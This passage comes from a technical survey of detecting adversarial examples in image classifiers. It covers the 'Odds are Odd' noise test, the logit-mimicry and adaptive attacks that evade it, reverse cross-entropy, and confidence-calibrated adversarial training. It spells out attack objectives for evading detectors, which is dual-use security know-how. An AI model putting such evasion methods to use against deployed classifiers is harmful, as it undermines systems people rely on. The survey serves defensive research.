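Adversarial examples are another case of inflated confidence. Against non-adaptive PGD on 14 CIFAR-10 networks, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.83 at a budget of 2/255, 0.80 at 4/255 and 0.73 at 8/255, while MSP did worse than guessing. The theorem helps explain the difference, because PGD usually produces large margins, and a mild change can flip the label across a large margin only by moving the logits a long way. A flip therefore shows that the logits moved far, which the original output alone does not show.

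Only some of the six changes expose these attacks. With random noise alone, the AUROC was 0.58, 0.22 and 0.06 at the three budgets, so at the two larger budgets the attacked images were usually more stable than natural ones. Measuring how far the features before the final layer moved under all six changes worked better than the consistency score, with AUROCs of 0.91, 0.94 and 0.89.

Kalita and Singh then gave the attacker knowledge of the consistency score. Their adaptive attack raises the loss on the true label while subtracting a penalty, with weight λ, for any change in label or confidence under the six operations. JPEG compression has no useful gradient because it rounds values, so the attack computes the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged. They ran 20 steps on each of four networks:

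| Budget | λ | Attacks that changed the label | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With λ = 5, the detector rated attacked images as more normal than natural ones in over 90% of random pairs (AUROC 0.09). But at 4/255, 94% of the attacked images kept their original label, and the attack had mainly made them more stable. The AUROC is therefore a poor measure of how well the detector catches the 6% that fooled the classifier. It could still have been 0.09 even if the detector had ranked all of those as more suspicious than every natural image.

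The conclusion is firmer at 8/255, where the detector was at best close to guessing on the successful attacks. The overall AUROC is an average over all the attacked images, and the attack succeeded on 9% of them. If the AUROC on those images had been much above 0.6, they alone would have pushed the overall figure past 0.05.

The results for λ = 1 may matter more to a defender, because most attacks succeeded and the detector only weakly separated attacked images from natural ones. The study does not report how many attacks both fooled the classifier and escaped detection at a fixed false alarm rate, which is the measure of success Bryniarski and colleagues would use.

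The fall in attack success shows that changing the label and keeping the output stable conflicted under this objective, but not that images with both properties are rare. Slight changes near a decision boundary can flip the prediction, so the penalty is high there and may have kept the attack from crossing the boundary. The penalty on divergence may have had a similar effect in Hendrycks and Gimpel's test.

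Kalita and Singh tried only one objective. They acknowledge that stronger attacks might remove the trade-off, and they do not claim robustness. He et al. had already found CIFAR-10 images that were misclassified but gave steadier outputs than natural images, though they tested fewer operations and did not limit the change to each pixel.

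## The Odds are Odd: a noise test on logits and the attacks that defeated it

Noise can change an adversarial image's logits a lot while leaving its label and confidence the same. Suppose an attack makes the wrong class's logit 30 higher than any other, and noise reduces the gap to 18. With ten classes, the MSP is 1 to six decimal places in both cases, so a detector that compares probabilities detects no change. This may be why Kalita and Singh's consistency score did so badly with random noise alone.

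In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) built a detector that measures how the logits change when noise is added to the input. They reported that it caught 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and that even an attacker who knew about it could not evade it. By 2020, two other teams had evaded it almost completely.

### Measuring drift towards another class

The "odds" in the title are log-odds. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities, and the test uses only such differences. It works as follows:

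1. Run the image x through the classifier and note the predicted class y. For every other class i, record the gap Δᵢ(x) = zᵢ(x) − z_y(x), which is negative because y has the largest logit.
2. Make many copies of the image, add fresh random noise η to each, and measure the same gaps again.
3. Average the change in each gap. A positive change means that the noise has moved the image towards class i.
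4. Standardise the change, using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the changes that noise causes in natural images, computed separately for each pair of classes.
5. Flag the image if the result for any class i exceeds the threshold for that pair.

In symbols, the score for class i is

$$\bar{g}_{y,i}(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[\Delta_i(x+\eta) - \Delta_i(x)\right] - \mu_{y,i}}{\sigma_{y,i}}$$

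The fourth step matters because noise moves pictures towards some classes more than others. Suppose that noise moves natural dog pictures towards "cat" by 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, but towards "truck" by only 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A shift of 1.4 towards "cat" is then an unremarkable 0.8 standard deviations above average, while the same shift towards "truck" is 6 above.

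Roth and colleagues also used the test to correct the predicted label. If the detector flags an image, the system can replace the predicted class with the class whose score exceeds its threshold by the most. They got better results from a small second classifier trained on all the scores.

The test is slow because the full version draws 256 noisy copies for each of several types and strengths of noise, then takes a majority vote. Roth and colleagues found that using one well-chosen type of noise and fewer copies worked nearly as well and cut the running time about tenfold.

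### Why noise should expose an attack

If an attack stops at the decision boundary, noise can easily push the image back across it. Roth and colleagues ruled this out as the explanation for their results because their PGD images were, on average, farther from the nearest boundary than the natural images were (0.37 versus 0.27 in ℓ2 distance).

"The Odds are Odd" suggests instead that an adversarial image lies in a narrow cone. Moving from the natural image along the attack's direction makes the wrong class more and more likely. But the attack has fitted this direction closely to one image and one network, and a small turn to the side leads back towards the true class. Random noise moves an image with thousands of pixel values almost entirely sideways. In the paper's plots, the true class surrounds the adversarial image on most sides.

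The drift is also naturally towards the true class, because the adversarial image is still so close to the original. At a budget of 8/255, it was about 13 times closer to its original than to any other image in the dataset.

"Surrounded" is a little too strong, because in an example that Roth and colleagues plotted, noise raised the true class's probability faster than any other class's but never made it the most likely. This is why they measured drift instead of simply classifying the noisy image.

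Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, later checked the geometry on other networks. For each image, they found the strongest noise at which at least 70% of noisy copies kept their label. On VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, this level averaged 0.0146 for natural pictures of goldfinches and 0.0011 for attacked ones. Convolutional networks trained on MNIST showed a similar difference. The simplest MNIST networks showed the reverse. One averaged 1.92 for natural digits and 12.22 for attacked ones. Fooling those networks took such large changes that the attacked images were often more stable than real digits.

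The true class did not always return. In one goldfinch example it reappeared over only a short range of noise levels before other classes replaced it, and in some examples it never became the most common label. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) also found that the most likely class around an adversarial image is often not the original one. If a third class replaces the adversarial one, Roth and colleagues' test could still flag the image, because it looks for drift towards any class, but the corrected label would be wrong.

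### Results before anyone attacked the test properly

Roth and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at 8/255 and five ImageNet networks at 2/255. On their best CIFAR-10 network, a wide ResNet, the test caught 99.1% of attacked images and flagged 0.2% of natural ones. On the two smaller networks, it caught 95.0% and 93.8%, with false alarm rates of 0.8% and 1.4%. On ImageNet, it caught at least 99.6% on every network, with at most 1.9% false alarms. Label repair raised the wide ResNet's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 2.6% to 92.7% and barely lowered its accuracy on natural images.

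Roth and colleagues then tried an attacker who knew about the test. This attacker adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout, running PGD on a loss averaged over 100 noisy copies of the image so that the wrong label would survive the noise. Detection on the wide ResNet fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% false alarms. They also tried following the gradient through the test itself, which worked less well. They considered the detection rates and the repaired accuracies remarkably high compared with the undefended network.

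### Logit mimicry

The attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) tries to reproduce the logits that natural images of the target class have, both with and without noise, because an image that only keeps its wrong label under noise can still have unusual logits.

The attacker first runs natural images through the classifier and averages their logits for each predicted class t. This gives a profile h_t, which is a list of ten numbers for CIFAR-10. Repeating the process with noisy copies gives a second profile, h′_t. The attack then runs PGD to minimise

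$$\alpha\,\|z(x') - h_t\|_2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|z(x'+\eta) - h'_t\|_2$$

where x′ is the attacked image and α is 0.25, so three quarters of the weight goes to the noisy logits. The attack needs no separate term for the label. An image whose logits match the average truck's will be classified as a truck.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet-56 classifier for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and 50 steps. They also built a stronger detector to attack, a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Its input is the image's ten logits followed by the average of each logit over 256 noisy copies of the image. Unlike the original test, it can learn any pattern in these 20 numbers, including the overall level of the logits.

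The table shows the share of attacked images caught at a 5% false alarm rate. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise on a brightness scale from −1 to 1. The ordinary attack is PGD with Carlini and Wagner's κ loss, and the noise-averaged attack is the kind Roth and colleagues had tried.

| Detector | Noise level | Ordinary attack | Noise-averaged attack | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
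| Roth and colleagues' test | 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| Roth and colleagues' test | 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| Roth and colleagues' test | 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Roth and colleagues' test | 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |
| Trained network | 0.01 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| Trained network | 0.1 | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| Trained network | 1 | 99.7% | 81.6% | 0.2% |
| Trained network | 10 | 99.0% | 92.0% | 0.1% |

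Every attack fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. With mimicry, the original test caught at most 2.2% of attacked images and the trained network at most 1.6%. Both figures are below the false alarm rate on natural images. This is expected for images aimed at a class average, since most real images of trucks, for example, have logits further from the truck average.

Noise at level 10 pushes more than 90% of pixel values to the minimum or maximum, so little of the picture remains. The noisy logits must then be much the same for every input, so any difference in drift comes mainly from the original logits, and the test mostly detects overconfidence. It still caught 98.6% of ordinary attacks, probably because Hosseini and colleagues had set κ to 50, which requires an extremely large logit margin.

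### Why surviving the noise was not enough

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explained the failure of the noise-averaged attack by splitting the drift into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[z_i(x+\eta) - z_y(x+\eta)\right]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z_y(x) - z_i(x)}_{s_2}$$

The first part, s₁, is high if noise tends to move the image into class i. The second, s₂, is high if the classifier strongly preferred y to i before the noise. To pass the test, an attacker must keep the sum low. These invented numbers show how different attacks fare:

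| Image | Lead of y over i before noise (s₂) | Average lead after noise (−s₁) | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Attack that stops near the boundary | 0.5 | −5 | 5.5 |
| Ordinary PGD | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Noise-averaged PGD | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Attack that copies natural logits | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Averaging PGD's loss over noise makes the wrong label more stable but doesn't limit that label's lead before noise is added, which can grow far beyond a natural image's. The wrong label of the image in the fourth row is very stable, but the image still fails the test.

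Tramèr and colleagues therefore chose a natural image of another class and ran PGD to minimise the squared distance between its logits and those of the attacked image. They used the code that Roth and colleagues had released, at the same budget of 8/255. This attack ignored the noise and always fooled the classifier. The test caught 17% of the adversarial images when it used one type of noise, but only 10% when it used ten, because combining them meant relaxing the thresholds to avoid extra false alarms. When the attack also matched the logits averaged over noise, the test caught none.

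This attack differs from mimicry mainly in that it copies the logits of a real image rather than a class average, which may not closely resemble the logits of any single image. Both attacks defeated this test, but copying a real image seems safer for an attacker, because a defender might notice a stream of inputs whose logits are all unusually close to the average.

Roth and colleagues thought it would be difficult to attack their second classifier, which corrects labels, partly because it receives only nine numbers for each image and those numbers depend on random noise. The later attacks suggest that the short input is a weakness, because an attacker can adjust thousands of pixel values to bring only a few outputs into a natural range. The randomness adds little protection because the test averages over the noise, and an attacker can do the same.

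### Retraining the detector

A defender who knows about mimicry can train a detector on it. Hosseini and colleagues trained their 20-number detector on mimicry images, and it then caught 62.7% of new ones at a 5% false alarm rate. So mimicry leaves traces in the logits that the earlier detectors missed.

The attacker then added the new detector to the loss. If p is the probability that the detector gives to "natural", the loss becomes

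$$\alpha\,L_{\text{mimicry}} + (1-\alpha)(-\ln p)$$

with α again 0.25. This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 1.7% of the images.

Hosseini and colleagues next let the two sides take turns. In each of 25 rounds they attacked the current detector, then trained it for five more passes on 1,000 of the new adversarial images and 1,000 natural ones. At the end, they ran the adaptive attack once more against the finished detector:

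| Detector | Plain mimicry caught | Adaptive attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on mimicry images | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Retrained for 25 rounds | 83.1% | 2.9% |

The retraining improved detection of an attack that the attacker had already abandoned. Against the current attack it made almost no difference.

### Do logit statistics fail in general?

Hosseini and colleagues concluded that logits "cannot be used to detect adversarial examples", and that an attacker can always find new images that evade both the network and any detector. Their evidence is strong for the system they tested. With 1,000 test images, chance could shift the final 2.9% by only about a percentage point. Tramèr and colleagues got an equally clear result on a different network. It was also reasonable to let the attacker adapt to the detector, since in a white-box test the detector is fixed before the attack begins.

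The claim that detection from logits "cannot" work is much stronger. To support it, an attack would have to make the logits of adversarial images indistinguishable from those of natural images. Any detector that used only those logits would then flag both at the same rate, however it was trained. The 62.7% result shows that plain mimicry does not achieve this. The later rounds show only that the attacker could find a weakness in each detector produced by one training scheme, so a better detector could still exist.

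The scheme could probably be improved. The detector was small, and each round used only 1,000 adversarial images, all made against its latest version. The detector's 20 inputs also omit much of the information in the noisy copies, such as how much the logits vary between them. An attacker could add this variation to the loss too, but each added term makes the search harder, and these experiments don't show how many terms an attacker could add and still succeed within the budget of 8/255.

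A more important limitation is that the classifier itself never changed. An attacker can move an ordinary network's logits almost anywhere with a small change to the input. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this is hard with adversarially trained classifiers, so matching another class's logits would probably fail on them. The team left open how well the noise test would work on such a classifier and whether a better attack on the combination exists.

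Detectors can also examine hidden layers. According to a survey, *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), adversarial images that are indistinguishable from natural ones at one layer may stand out at others. A result about logits therefore may not hold for features. But the same survey describes an attack that makes the features at every layer resemble natural ones simultaneously. The attack evaded four adversarial detectors, two dataset-shift detectors and one OOD detector.

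A defender can also test inputs in groups, which may expose patterns that no single image shows. *USAD* (2026) presents a statistical test that does this. It had a detection rate of 82% with only ten examples, even when the attacker ran PGD on a loss that included the test statistic. This is encouraging, but a better loss might also defeat USAD, as happened with Roth and colleagues' test after the noise-averaged attack had looked like a fair adaptive attack. An attacker also may not need to send ten adversarial images together.

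Researchers still propose noise tests for single images. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) add mild Gaussian noise to a medical scan and flag the scan if the prediction changes by more than twice the standard deviation seen in natural scans. They tested three classifiers on chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. Averaged over the FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool attacks, the method caught 94.8% of attacked scans with 3.0% false alarms.

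These classifiers choose between two classes, healthy and diseased. If a wrong prediction changes, it must change to the correct class, because there is no third class to take over. But an attacker trying to imitate a natural scan would need to match only two numbers, the output before the noise and the average output after it.

### Attackers who cannot see the network

Both successful attacks used the classifier's gradients. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, asked whether the test still protects against an attacker without them. Their attacker has some or all of the training images and can submit inputs to the defended system, which returns a label or a rejection. The attacker trains a substitute network on these labels, creates adversarial inputs against the substitute and submits them to the defended system. The attack's loss has no term for the noise test,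 so the attack adapts to the test only through the labels.

Mahmood and colleagues measured how many more attacks failed with the defence than without it. An attack fails if the system gives the correct label or rejects the image. These are the results for the most effective attack, a relative of PGD that carries momentum from one step to the next, when the attacker had all the training data:

| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
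|---|---|---|
| Attacks that failed, no defence | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Attacks that failed, with the test | 57.8% | 13.5% |
| Accuracy on natural images, no defence | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy on natural images, with the test | 71.4% | 75.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the test gained 31.9 points over an undefended network, and only one of the other eight defences gained more than 25. With less training data, the attacker was weaker and the gain was smaller. Averaged over five amounts of data, from 1% to 100%, the gain was 19.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST.

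Mahmood and colleagues suggest that rejection helps partly by giving the attacker less information. Their attacker's substitute model has no class for rejected inputs, so the attacker discards every image the system rejects and has fewer labels to train the substitute on.

These gains are less impressive given the loss of accuracy on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the test blocked about 43% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but the defended system also lost about 23% of the natural images that it would otherwise have labelled correctly, presumably to false alarms. Rejecting 23% of all inputs at random would have lowered the attack success rate by about 17 percentage points, more than half of the measured gain. On Fashion-MNIST, the test blocked less than 3% of the attacks that would have worked, while the system lost about 19% of correctly labelled natural images, which is much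 worse than rejecting inputs at random. These comparisons are rough because the attacker trained a different substitute for each system.

These false alarm rates are far above the 1% or so that Roth and colleagues reported. Mahmood and colleagues wrote their own version of the test, with one type of noise and thresholds set using weak PGD attacks, so part of the difference may come from these settings. Even so, an attacker with no access to the weights and no special loss got past the test 42% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 86% of the time on Fashion-MNIST. This may be because the attacker's image has to fool two different networks, and a perturbation that still works on a second network may also still work after some noise is added.

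## Training a classifier so that its confidence drops under attack

The detectors described so far use the classifier without changing how it is trained. A defender can also change the training so that abnormal inputs are easier to detect from the output. Some methods train on OOD images to lower confidence. Two others are designed for adversarial examples. Reverse cross-entropy evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes on natural images, and confidence-calibrated adversarial training lowers the classifier's confidence on attacked images.

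### Reverse cross-entropy

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class. This loss ignores how the wrong classes share the rest. The outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.98, 0.019, 0.001) both have a loss of 0.02 if the first class is correct. Pang and colleagues wanted the wrong classes to have equal shares on every natural image, so that an unequal split would suggest an attack. They measure equality with the non-maximal entropy:

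$$-\sum_{i\neq \hat y} q_i \ln q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\neq\hat y} p_j}$$

Here ŷ is the predicted class. With ten classes, the value reaches its maximum of ln 9, or about 2.20, when the nine other classes are equally likely. It is close to 0 when a single runner-up has nearly all of the remaining probability.

Their training first teaches the network to be wrong in an even-handed way. For an image of class y, the reversed label gives y a probability of 0 and each of the other K − 1 classes 1/(K − 1). The loss is

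$$L_R = -\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq y}\ln p_i$$

With three classes and a probability of 0.02 on the true one, the loss is 0.71 if the other two have 0.49 each, but 1.32 if they have 0.90 and 0.08. The loss is lowest when the true class has zero probability and the others have equal probabilities. After training, the network's logits are multiplied by −1 so that the true class gets the highest probability. For example, reversed logits of (−5, 0, 0) become (5, 0, 0), which gives the first class a probability of 0.987 and the others 0.007 each.

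An attack that moves an image straight toward one wrong class makes that class more probable than the other wrong classes, which lowers the non-maximal entropy. An attacker who keeps the wrong classes equally probable has to raise them all together, and reaches the decision boundary where all K classes tie and confidence is only 1/K. A detector can flag either case. But this argument covers only images at the boundary. If the attacker continues until the network responds to the image as it does to a typical truck, the other nine classes will be roughly equally probable again, as they are for real trucks.

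For their main detector, Pang and colleagues therefore use kernel density, the measure of how common an image's features are that Feinman and colleagues had proposed:

$$KD(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{z}_n-\mathbf{z}\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The sum runs over the N training images of the predicted class, **z** and **z**ₙ are feature vectors from the last hidden layer, and σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. The detector flags images whose density is below a threshold.

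These are the AUROCs on CIFAR-10 for attacks that ignored the detector. In each pair, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second for reverse cross-entropy:

| Attack | MSP | Non-maximal entropy | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.5% / 92.6% | 66.9% / 91.4% | 99.7% / 98.0% |
| BIM | 0.0% / 0.7% | 64.6% / 70.2% | 100% / 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 99.5% / 99.6% | 50.2% / 94.7% | 95.3% / 98.2% |
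| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 10 | 0.0% / 0.2% | 28.8% / 53.6% | 75.4% / 91.8% |

The new training does not help MSP detect adversarial inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. It greatly improves non-maximal entropy against attacks that stop near the decision boundary, but with κ = 10 that metric is still barely better than guessing. Only kernel density works well against all four attacks, and it uses hidden features instead of the softmax output.

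### The white-box attack on kernel density

Carlini and Wagner had already defeated kernel density on ordinary networks by adding a penalty for low density to their attack. Pang and colleagues ran the same attack on both kinds of network. It aims for a density above the median of the training images:

| Dataset and training | Average change, in brightness levels | Images that missed the density target |
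|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 17.12 | 1% |
| MNIST, reverse cross-entropy | 31.59 | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 1.26 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, reverse cross-entropy | 3.89 | 12% |

The average is a root mean square over all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 255. Pang and colleagues say people can see the noise on the attacked images, and conclude that the method resists white-box attacks. This is plausible for MNIST. But for CIFAR-10, a change of 3.89 levels is an ℓ2 change of about 0.85 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is smaller than the 1.1 that Carlini and Wagner needed against dropout and found imperceptible. An attack that misses its target may also still go undetected, because half of the training images have a density below the median, and a usable detector has to accept most of those.

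The attack used κ = 0, so its images lay near the boundary and MSP could still flag them. With κ = 5, no image reached the density target. The same was true of the ordinary network, so the attack, or the combination of the two scores, explains the result better than reverse cross-entropy does.

No outside team seems to have published an attack on reverse cross-entropy itself, and the evidence for the method still comes mostly from one attack run by its inventors. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a link between robust detection and robust classification and used it to check the claims of 14 detectors, which did not include reverse cross-entropy.

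### Labels that fade as the perturbation grows

Ordinary adversarial training requires the network to give the right label confidently everywhere within the budget. It says nothing about what should happen beyond, and attackers often find confident mistakes just outside. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, instead teach the network to become unsure as an attack moves away from the natural image. They call the method CCAT, and it works as follows:

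1. Split each training batch in half and leave one half unchanged.
2. For each image in the other half, use PGD to find the change δ, within the budget ε, that gives any wrong class the highest possible probability.
3. Replace the label of the attacked image with a mixture of the true label and a uniform distribution.
4. Update the network on both halves with the usual cross-entropy.

The mixture is

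$$\tilde y = \lambda(\delta)\,\mathrm{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda(\delta))\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

where onehot(y) gives the true class a probability of 1, ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, and ρ is 10. With ten classes, the targets fade quickly:

| Share of the budget used | λ | Target for the true class | Target for each other class |
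|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 |
| 25% | 0.056 | 0.151 | 0.094 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The target becomes flat by the edge of the budget, and Stutz and colleagues expect the network's output to stay flat beyond it. At test time, the system rejects any input whose MSP is below a threshold, which they set so that it rejects at most 1% of correctly classified natural images.

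They also use a toy problem to show why this could preserve accuracy. It has only two possible inputs, exactly ε apart, with different labels. Adversarial training requires each input's label to hold at the other input too, so the best classifier gets the rarer one wrong. CCAT instead trains for a uniform output at distance ε, which does not contradict the natural label, so the best classifier gets both right.

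### Errors after rejection

A rejected attack doesn't produce a wrong label, so Stutz and colleagues count only errors on inputs the classifier accepts. Their robust error is the number of test images for which the attacker can find an accepted version with a wrong label, divided by the number with at least one accepted version within the budget, whether its label is right or wrong. If 980 of 1,000 images have an accepted version and 490 of those have one with a wrong label, the error is 50%.

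To attack their own method, they ran PGD to maximise the probability of a wrong class, for 1,000 steps from 11 starting points. The attack undid any step that failed to improve its objective and then tried a smaller one. They combined this with six other attacks, five of them black-box, and kept the most confident mistake found for each image. The table gives the resulting errors, with adversarial training (AT) first and CCAT second. Both methods trained on half natural and half attacked images, and both could reject:

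| Attack | MNIST | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0% / 0.1% | 2.5% / 2.1% | 15.5% / 6.7% |
| per-pixel limit used in training | 1.7% / 7.4% | 56.0% / 39.1% | 62.7% / 68.4% |
| larger per-pixel limit | 100% / 11.9% | 88.4% / 53.1% | 93.7% / 92.4% |
| limit on ℓ2 change | 81.5% / 0.3% | 99.4% / 29.0% | 98.4% / 52.2% |
| limit on total absolute change | 24.6% / 1.8% | 99.5% / 31.7% | 98.4% / 58.8% |
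| limit on number of changed pixels | 23.9% / 14.8% | 73.6% / 3.5% | 74.4% / 23.0% |
| any change to the image's border | 73.7% / 0.2% | 33.6% / 3.7% | 78.7% / 66.1% |

The per-pixel limit used in training was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other two datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. CCAT does worse than AT against this attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it does better in every row below, often by a wide margin. Doubling the limit on CIFAR-10 nearly defeats both methods.

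On SVHN, the best single run against CCAT produced an error of 23.6%, while all the runs together produced 39.1%. For AT, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues took the larger gap for CCAT as a sign that it is harder to attack. The gap also suggests that each run missed many of CCAT's mistakes and that a better search would find more, so readers should have been cautious about the result.

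### Stronger attacks on CCAT

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) built such a search in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. It runs PGD towards each wrong class separately, tries several step sizes and keeps the best result, whereas the original attack targeted whichever wrong class scored highest. Trying each class separately probably helps because a nearly flat output gives little indication of which class is worth targeting.

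They retrained CCAT and measured the share of images that it classifies correctly when unattacked and for which the attacker finds no accepted mistake. The second column below is 100% minus the original robust error:

| Dataset and per-pixel limit | Original paper, all attacks | Retrained, original PGD | Retrained, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.6% | 88.5% | 83.2% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 88.1% | 85.3% | 75.5% |
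| SVHN, about 8/255 | 60.9% | 64.1% | 45.3% |
| SVHN, about 16/255 | 46.9% | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, about 8/255 | 31.6% | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10, about 16/255 | 7.6% | 38.2% | 8.8% |

The comparison with the original paper is rough, because Chen and colleagues measured success slightly differently and, on the colour images, let the threshold reject 5% of correctly classified natural images. Under the new attack, the CIFAR-10 figures are about as poor as the original ones, the MNIST figures are somewhat lower, and most of the claimed protection against larger changes on SVHN disappears. Chen and colleagues tested only attacks that limit the change to each pixel, so it is unclear how well the results for other kinds of attack would hold up.

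Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, had found a similar weakness with attacks that target only the classifier. Under ordinary PGD at 8/255, 51.7% of the labels that CCAT returned on CIFAR-10 were correct. Under an attack that tried each wrong class in turn, this fell to 34.2%. For TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for natural and attacked images, the figure fell only from 57.6% to 53.7%.

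An attacker may also want CCAT to reject an image. Chen and colleagues found that an attacker could force a rejection for 99.3% of MNIST test images by changing each pixel by at most 0.02. For every CIFAR-10 test image, the attacker could either get a mistake accepted by changing each pixel by at most 8/255 or force a rejection with a twentieth of that budget. An 8-bit file cannot store such a small change, but a change of one brightness level is probably enough. This is unsurprising because, with a training budget of 0.03, the target confidence is only 0.32 for an attack that moves pixels by one level.

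### Accuracy, cost and the size of attack covered

Pang and colleagues trained with reverse cross-entropy for the usual number of steps, with little effect on accuracy. A 32-layer network had an error of 7.0% on natural CIFAR-10 images, compared with 7.1% after ordinary training. CCAT had an error of 10.1% before rejection, compared with 8.3% for an ordinary network and 16.6% for AT.

CCAT takes about as much compute as AT, because both attack images throughout training. Stutz and colleagues used 40 PGD steps, each of which takes about as much compute as an ordinary training pass. Attacking half of every batch therefore multiplies the compute needed for training by roughly 20, and attacking the whole batch multiplies it by roughly 40.

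As for attack size, reverse cross-entropy has no budget built into its training, and its inventors report only the average change that their attacker needed. The other methods can be compared directly. These are Chen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Accuracy on accepted natural images | Natural images rejected | Withstood attack, 8/255 | Withstood attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
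| AT, no rejection | 84.8% | 0% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| AT, rejects low MSP | 90.6% | 13.0% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| TRADES, rejects low MSP | 86.6% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| CCAT | 93.2% | 9.1% | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| AT, rectified confidence | 89.4% | 12.1% | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| AT, consistency check | 89.1% | 9.6% | 56.7% | 17.1% |

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) has the best accuracy on natural images and the worst resistance to attack. On MNIST with perturbations of size 0.4, however, CCAT withstood 75.5% of attacks and standard adversarial training (AT) withstood none. Adding a threshold on the maximum softmax probability to AT gains only 2.4 points at a perturbation size of 8/255, so most of AT's protection comes from the classifier itself.

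Pang, Zhang and colleagues proposed rectified confidence. They train a small extra network to output a number between 0 and 1 that, multiplied by the MSP, matches the probability of the true class. If the match were perfect, then among inputs with an MSP above 0.5, the product would be above 0.5 for correct predictions and below 0.5 for wrong ones, so wrong predictions would be easy to reject. In practice the extra network also makes mistakes, and in this test the method did no better than plain MSP at 8/255.

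Chen and colleagues proposed the consistency check, which runs ten PGD steps on each incoming image and rejects the image if a change of about 1.4 brightness levels can alter the label. The check withstood the most attacks, but they also designed the attacks on it, and it adds computation to every prediction.

### Training for rejection in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has returned to the question of whether robust classifiers know when they are wrong. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared six existing forms of adversarial training with their own, called EV-AT. In EV-AT, the network produces a non-negative amount of evidence eᵢ for each class, and the probabilities are

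$$p_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_K}, \qquad \alpha_i = e_i + 1$$

With no evidence, the output is uniform. Evidence of (8, 0, 0) gives probabilities of 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09. Training rewards evidence for the true class on natural images, discourages evidence for the other classes, and penalises any difference between the logarithms of the α values for natural and attacked versions of an image. EV-AT therefore trains the two outputs to match, unlike CCAT, which trains them to differ. The system rejects inputs whose probabilities have high entropy. These probabilities are exactly the softmax of the ln αᵢ, so the detection score still comes from a softmax output and only the training is new.

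Sournac and colleagues judge each method by its AUGRC, the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong, averaged over every possible acceptance rate. This mixes accuracy with the quality of the ranking. If a is the accuracy and AUROC measures how well the score separates wrong predictions from right ones,

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2 + a(1-a)(1-\mathrm{AUROC})$$

The last column below uses this formula to work back to the ranking. The results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with basic image augmentation:

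| Training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under attack | AUGRC (×100) | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.3 | 98% |
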